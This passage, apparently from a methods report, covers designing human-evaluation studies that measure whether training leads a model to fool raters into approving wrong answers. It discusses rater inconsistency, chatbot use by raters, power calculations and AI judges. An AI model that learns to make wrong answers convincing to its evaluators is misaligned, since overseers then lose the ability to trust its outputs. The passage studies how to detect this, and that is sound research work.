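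One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

The inconsistency rates for PRISM are hard to interpret because the main table reports inconsistency in 20% of 683 similar pairs, while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold reports 55% of 43,933. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so researchers can't screen it out by recruiting a certain kind of person.

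In the best-known result, leaving out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and draws from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts (7%). Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%. Li and colleagues had also selected borderline prompts for PluriHarms, so verdicts would probably flip less often in an ordinary dataset.

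The measure of inconsistency in this test is also open to question. It differs from the comparison of near-identical items and is a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means someone rates prompts on the same theme alike, but those prompts can range from harmless to dangerous. A person who rates every question about hacking as harmful gets a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a security student's question from a thief's gets a higher one. This might explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that difference as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive.

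### Why inconsistent raters look like fooled raters

Someone who answers at random approves about half of the wrong answers, and each approval counts as a false positive, just as if the model had deceived them. If a share u of raters answers at random, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − u) × f + u × 50%

where f is the rate among the others. Suppose training raises f from 30% to 50% and a fifth of the raters answer at random. The measured rate rises from 34% to 50%, so the study overstates how easily the starting model fooled people and understates the effect of training (16 points instead of 20). Random raters can also create an effect from nothing if they are unevenly distributed. With f at 30% for both versions, 10% random raters in the starting model's group and 40% in the trained model's would produce rates of 32% and 38%.

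Repeating items helps to tell the two kinds of rater apart. A rater who believes a wrong answer will usually approve it again an hour later, while a random rater will contradict the first verdict about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. They suggest repeats make up 5% to 8% of the work, which implies that each person judges about 200 items or more. In shorter studies, repeats have to take up a larger share of the work, and a study with four questions per person can't use them at all.

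Only the first verdict on a repeated item should count towards the false positive rate. A rater who is fooled by fluent writing every time will pass the consistency test, and should, because the study is meant to count such raters.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A participant may also pass the question to another language model. Xu and Malkin (2026) measured this in *A Penny for Your Prompts* by giving 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The survey had open-ended questions and paid $15 an hour. Participants came from two platforms and needed an approval rate above 98% on earlier tasks.

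The researchers recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from outside, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The researchers had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so the true rates are unknown. But the gap is far too large to come from small errors in the method, and it suggests that a high approval rate offers little protection against chatbot use.

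| Change to the survey | Platform | Suspected use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prolific | 8% |
| Request not to use AI, with a promise to comply | Prolific | 0% |
| Ten minutes instead of five | Prolific | 2% |
| None | MTurk | 83.7% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | At least 27.5% |

Neither difference on Prolific was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 50 people per group. Disabling copying and pasting reduced suspected AI use on MTurk, but 29.4% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, and leaving copying enabled so researchers can watch for it.

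Ordinary quality checks were less useful. Suspected users were, if anything, slower than other participants, so screening out fast responses would not have removed them. They did worse on a reading check (67% correct against 91%), perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. An odd question about whom participants would like to have dinner with worked well, as 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants.

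In February 2026, the researchers also tested agents that can operate a web browser. Google's Gemini completed none of its 90 survey attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed some, but none of the 30 in which the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30 attempts at that version, each time selecting the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI.

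A rating study is harder to protect from chatbot use than this survey, because a rater can copy an answer into a chatbot, read the verdict and click a button without pasting anything into the study. Asking for a short written reason for each verdict would give researchers more to examine. Recchia and colleagues had participants record their screens, but Xu and Malkin regard screen recording as a last resort because it intrudes on privacy.

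When raters defer to a chatbot, the effect on the results depends on which errors the chatbot catches. Suppose people approve 30% of the starting model's wrong answers and 50% of the trained model's, and 30% of raters defer to a chatbot. If the chatbot approves only 10% of wrong answers from either version, the measured approval rates are 24% and 38%, and the rise shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the polish that fools people also fools the chatbot, so that it approves 30% and 60%, the measured rates are 30% and 53%, and the rise grows to 23 points. In both cases the results partly reflect the chatbot's judgment instead of people's. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also make the same mistakes, which raises inter-rater agreement.

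### Results per rater, dropout and a second pool

Researchers should publish each rater's approval rates for right and wrong answers, separately for each version of the model. If the average false positive rate rises by 10 points, every rater could have become slightly easier to fool, or the rate could have risen by 50 points for a fifth of them and stayed the same for the rest. Wen and colleagues did part of this by reporting how many of their raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

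Rules for excluding raters should rely on separate items, such as repeats or obviously wrong answers. Excluding people because they approved the model's subtle errors would remove the raters the model had fooled. Studies should report results both with and without the excluded raters.

The report should state how many raters started and finished with each version. Researchers can also calculate how much the raters who dropped out could have changed the result. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 raters stayed and approved 45% of the wrong answers. The rate for the full group would be 36% if the other 20 would have approved none of them, and 56% if they would have approved all of them. A rise from 40% to 45% is within that range, so it would not be evidence of exploitation.

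A second pool of raters guards against design choices that happen to suit the first. Researchers use the first pool to settle the instructions, exclusion rules and approval threshold, and write these down before collecting verdicts from the second. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar with the unscreened labellers, who had produced no training data and still greatly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. In another test, they trained reward models on four groups of labellers. The models predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training.

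Those results show that the preferences were not peculiar to a few labellers, though both pools may accept the same persuasive error. InstructGPT's second group came from the same vendors as the first, so researchers studying exploitation would learn more by recruiting their second pool elsewhere. If the false positive rate rises by 20 points in one pool and by five in the other, they should report both figures, because the average would describe neither group.

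## How many raters and items a study needs

A study with too few raters can give a misleading result even if they are well chosen, because another ten people from the same population might judge differently. Different questions could also change the result. Researchers therefore have to decide, before recruiting anyone, how many raters and wrong answers they need to detect a rise in the false positive rate.

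### Power for a rise in the false positive rate

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting an effect usually means getting a p-value below 0.05, and researchers commonly aim for 80% power. To compare two false positive rates, the number of wrong outputs that raters must judge from each version of the model is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

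Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after training, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power.

In the general run by Wen and colleagues, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The terms in the square brackets are 1.37 and 0.57, and the square of their sum is 3.75. Dividing by 0.235² gives about 68 wrong outputs per version. The number grows quickly for smaller effects, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

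| Rise from 46.7% | Wrong outputs per version | Questions needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 points | 68 | about 480 |
| 10 points | 390 | about 2,700 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | about 11,000 |

The last column assumes that both versions answer 14% of questions wrongly, the share expected if accuracy rises as much as in the rerun by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. QuALITY has only 6,737 questions, too few to supply the matched errors needed to detect a five-point rise in a model that had improved that much.

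The formula treats the two sets of outputs as separate samples. With matched questions, researchers can use McNemar's test, which compares the two verdicts on each question and uses only the questions where they differ. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 51% of questions, and detecting the 23.5-point rise would take about 71 questions. If some questions mislead people whichever version argues for the answer, the verdicts might differ on only 35%, and about 48 questions would be enough.

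### What small studies get wrong

Low power also distorts the effects a study does find. Suppose the true rise is five points and a study uses 68 wrong outputs per version. The result will be significant only if the observed rate rises or falls by at least about 17 points, which happens about 9% of the time. Every significant rise will be at least three times the true size, and about 6% of significant results will point in the wrong direction. A nonsignificant result would also be of little use, because the margin of error is about 17 points either way.

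*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) looked for low statistical power in natural language processing research. It collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at one 2019 conference. Most (69%) used 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, three raters and 100 items gave too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

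Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation, which also works for designs too complicated for a formula. The researcher assumes an effect and some variation among raters and items, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. Since nobody knows the true effect in advance, they recommend repeating the simulation for a range of plausible values.

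### Verdicts from the same rater

The figure of 68 assumes that every verdict is independent. But one rater may approve almost everything, so seven verdicts from that person carry less information than one verdict from each of seven people. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per rater and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. If each rater judges seven wrong outputs and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.6. The requirement then rises from 68 wrong outputs per version to about 109, which takes about 16 raters.

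Ignoring how judgments are grouped by rater can make a test find differences that don't exist. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated studies in which all summarisation systems were equally good, so a correct test would find a difference only 5% of the time. Each study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people did all the judging, a standard t-test found a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 people, the rate was still about 8%. Of 95 published rating studies they surveyed, only 26 fully described how the work was divided among raters, so readers usually cannot correct for the problem.

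Steen and Markert also found that average scores can be stable even when people disagree about individual outputs. In their experiment, 60 raters scored the coherence of summaries, and agreement on single summaries was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22). When they split the data into halves that shared no raters or documents, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. A study with enough raters can therefore measure a difference between models even if agreement between raters is low.

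### Generalising to new raters and to new questions

A study with 1,000 questions and ten raters can show fairly precisely how training affected those ten people, but it says much less about the next ten. When every rater judges both versions, differences in general leniency mostly cancel. Differences in how much more easily the trained model fools each person do not cancel. Questions behave in the same way, since training may make some wrong answers far more convincing and leave others unchanged. For the change in the false positive rate,

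variance ≈ σ_r² / R + σ_q² / Q + 2σ_e² / J

where R is the number of raters, Q the number of questions and J the number of verdicts per version. The spread of the change among raters is σ_r, its spread among questions is σ_q, and σ_e is the remaining noise in a single verdict. The table assumes spreads of 20 points among raters and 30 points among questions, a σ_e² of 0.2, and one verdict per output.

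| Raters | Questions | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 200 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 200 | 6.7 points |

With ten raters, the standard error can't fall below 6.3 points, however many questions they judge. Twenty raters with 200 questions do as well as ten raters with 1,000.

A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account. For a yes-or-no verdict, it can take the form

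log-odds of approval = a + bT + (u_r + v_r T) + (s_q + w_q T)

where T is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the starting model. The term u_r is the leniency of rater r, and v_r is how much more, or less, that rater is swayed by the trained model than the average rater. The terms s_q and w_q do the same for question q. The effect of training on a typical rater and question is b. The model estimates how widely the other terms vary and makes the uncertainty about b correspondingly larger.

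Leaving out v_r and w_q can make a result look much more certain than it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. For one difference in correctness, a paired test on per-paper averages gave p = 0.046, while a mixed-effects model of individual comments gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the lower p-value to greater power. But the model let only the overall level of correctness vary from paper to paper, not the differences between reviewers, so it may also have understated the uncertainty.

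Researchers who prefer simpler tests can give each group of raters its own set of questions, average the verdicts within each group, and run the test on the averages. Steen and Markert recommend this as an alternative, but it requires planning the groups in advance.

### How large the study by Wen and colleagues was

Wen and colleagues' false positive rates cover only about 100 wrong answers per version. In question answering, 35 people shared the work, so each judged about three of these wrong answers per version if the work was split evenly. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.2, and detecting a 23.5-point rise takes about 82 wrong answers per version, which is fewer than the study had.

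The programming study was much smaller. Detecting a rise as large as the one it found (18.3 points, from 29.6%) takes about 110 independent wrong programs per version. If ten raters each judge about ten wrong programs from each version, the design effect is 1.9, and the number needed rises to about 210 per version. A repeat of the study at its original size would have roughly an even chance of detecting a true rise of 18.3 points.

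This calculation is useful only for planning a repeat. Card and colleagues warn against calculating an experiment's power from its own result, because the observed effect may be exaggerated. If so, a repeat would need even more raters.

The reported p-value of 0.049 comes from a paired test of the raters' error rates. If the test was two-sided and the average change per rater was close to the overall 14.4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 29 points. The direction of the effect is somewhat more certain than its size. Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the trained model's programs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

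Adding raters or questions does not address variation between training runs. Retraining a model with a different random seed can produce different behaviour, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll saw when some of their runs settled on answer A and others on B. If a study trains one model per reward, its p-values apply only to those models. To draw conclusions about the training method, researchers need to train several models per reward and include the differences between them in the analysis.

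### More items or more ratings per item

With money for 300 verdicts, researchers could have one person judge each of 300 wrong outputs or ten people judge each of 30. Verdicts on the same output also tend to agree, so the design effect applies here too, with m as the number of ratings per output. If the correlation between those ratings is 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| Outputs | Ratings per output | Equivalent independent verdicts |
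|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 188 |
| 30 | 10 | 81 |

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion with real data. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments from professional translators, drew simulated studies from them, and measured how often a repeat study confirmed the differences found in the first. Rating each document once was consistently more reliable than rating half as many documents twice. Steen and Markert found the same for summaries.

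Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to contradict this. They simulated ratings modelled on datasets of offensive and toxic language, and found that, on a fixed budget, a study could detect differences more reliably with as many as 100 ratings per item.

The disagreement comes mainly from what the studies measured. Homan and colleagues compared models by how far their average response to each item was from the average human response. That distance includes any noise in the item's average, so each item needs many ratings. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, more items worked better. They also treated each rating as independent of the person who gave it, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

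A false positive rate is a plain average of verdicts, so one rating per output is usually best. More ratings are worthwhile when the question concerns individual outputs, such as which wrong answers fool a majority of people. They also help when wrong outputs are expensive to obtain. If finding and labelling one wrong output costs C and one rating costs c, the most efficient number of ratings per output is about

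√[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same output. With ρ at 0.3 and an expert label that costs as much as ten ratings, the answer is about five. When an answer key supplies the labels almost for free, it is one.

Sometimes a study cannot get more wrong outputs. If 36 of 250 questions qualify, ten ratings of each are equivalent to about 97 independent ratings, and adding more ratings per question cannot raise that number above 120. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a 23.5-point rise but not a 10-point one.

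Riley and colleagues also recommend having the same person rate every system's output for a given input, which roughly doubled reliability in their English–German data. Studies of exploitation can't follow this advice, because no rater should judge both versions' answers to the same question. The next best arrangement was to give each rater equally many outputs from each version, on different questions. The raters were experts at a familiar task, and Riley and colleagues caution that the advice may apply less well to non-experts.

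### Using a pilot to choose the design

The formulas need values for the spread among raters and questions, which published studies rarely report. A small pilot can supply them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a method that psychologists developed for human raters to AI judges. It estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, then projects the standard error of other designs before anyone runs them.

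In a safety benchmark, the judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Messing also shows that adding items without adding judges can make confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on Chatbot Arena data with 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around that judge's own bias. A study that added more answers but kept the same ten human raters would have the same problem.

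A pilot for an exploitation study should include outputs from both versions, because it has to estimate how much the change between them varies from person to person. This estimate will be rough. If ten raters show a spread of 20 points, the true spread could be about 14 to 37, so it is safer to plan for a value above the estimate.

### Using model judgments to reduce human reviews

An AI judge can rate thousands of outputs cheaply, but replacing people with it is risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on raw AI scores gave too many false alarms. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false alarms was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. A plausible reason is that an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias towards one model becomes statistically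 significant. AI judges are known to prefer longer and more confident answers, which training on human approval may also encourage.

The alternative is to let the AI judge rate every output, have people rate a random subset, and use the difference between them to correct the AI's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the size of the subset. Suppose a study would need n* human ratings without any AI help. If the AI judge rates N outputs, the number of human ratings falls to

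n = N / [1 + (N / n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. With n* at 200, R² at 0.7 and 2,000 outputs, people need to rate only 65. With 400 outputs, they need to rate 92. However many outputs the judge rates, the number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − R²), or 60 in this example.

The savings nearly disappear when the judge predicts poorly. With R² at 0.1 and n* at 100, a judge that rates 200 outputs reduces the human ratings needed only to 95. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if R² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with R² below 0.2 too poor to use. His software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

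If the judge is better at some kinds of output than others, people should review more of the kinds it handles badly. In one of Kim's examples, R² was 0.8 for half of the outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best split of human ratings between the halves needed 94 ratings, while another split that gave the same precision needed 195.

### When the judge is misled in the same way as people

Kim's method assumes that human ratings are the gold standard. This is correct for measuring approval, because the raters' verdicts are what the researchers want to know. It is even an advantage if the judge approves the same wrong answers as people do, since it then predicts their verdicts well.

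The judge's predictions may get worse once the model has been trained, however. Suppose people approve 47% of the starting model's wrong answers and 70% of the trained model's, while the judge approves 40% and 50%. If researchers calculate the correction from the starting model alone (plus 7 points) and apply it to both, they will report a rise from 47% to 57%, less than half of the true rise. People therefore need to rate a random subset of each model's answers. The required sample size also depends on how well the judge predicts people's ratings of the trained model's answers. If R² is 0.7 in the pilot but 0.4 for those answers, the 65 human ratings in Kim's example give about as much precision as 106 would without the judge, instead of 200.

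Using the method to estimate correctness is riskier. Suppose half of the trained model's answers are right, and both the judge and ordinary raters approve 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 70% of the answers. Raters checking a random subset also approve 70%, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 70%, with a narrow margin of error. Experts checking the same subset against sources would find that about 50% are correct. The correction removes only errors that the people checking the subset can detect, so the subset must have gold labels.

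### Deciding the analysis in advance

A study that tests three training signals on four measures runs 12 tests. If training changed nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one gave p < 0.05. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one main measure, such as the false positive rate on matched questions, and correcting for the number of main tests.

The choice of correction for multiple tests can change which results count as significant. Wen and colleagues reported p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 for their three training signals. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.017, so the programming result would not be significant. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, so all three would be significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*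 (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, to a stated set of main tests and labelled the rest exploratory.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting any data. For a study of rater exploitation, the plan should state the main measure, the smallest rise worth detecting, the number of raters and questions, the rules for excluding people, whether "unsure" counts as rejection, and the statistical model. It should also state when data collection will stop, because when there is no real effect, researchers who test after every batch and stop at the first p-value below 0.05 will find one far more than 5% of the time.
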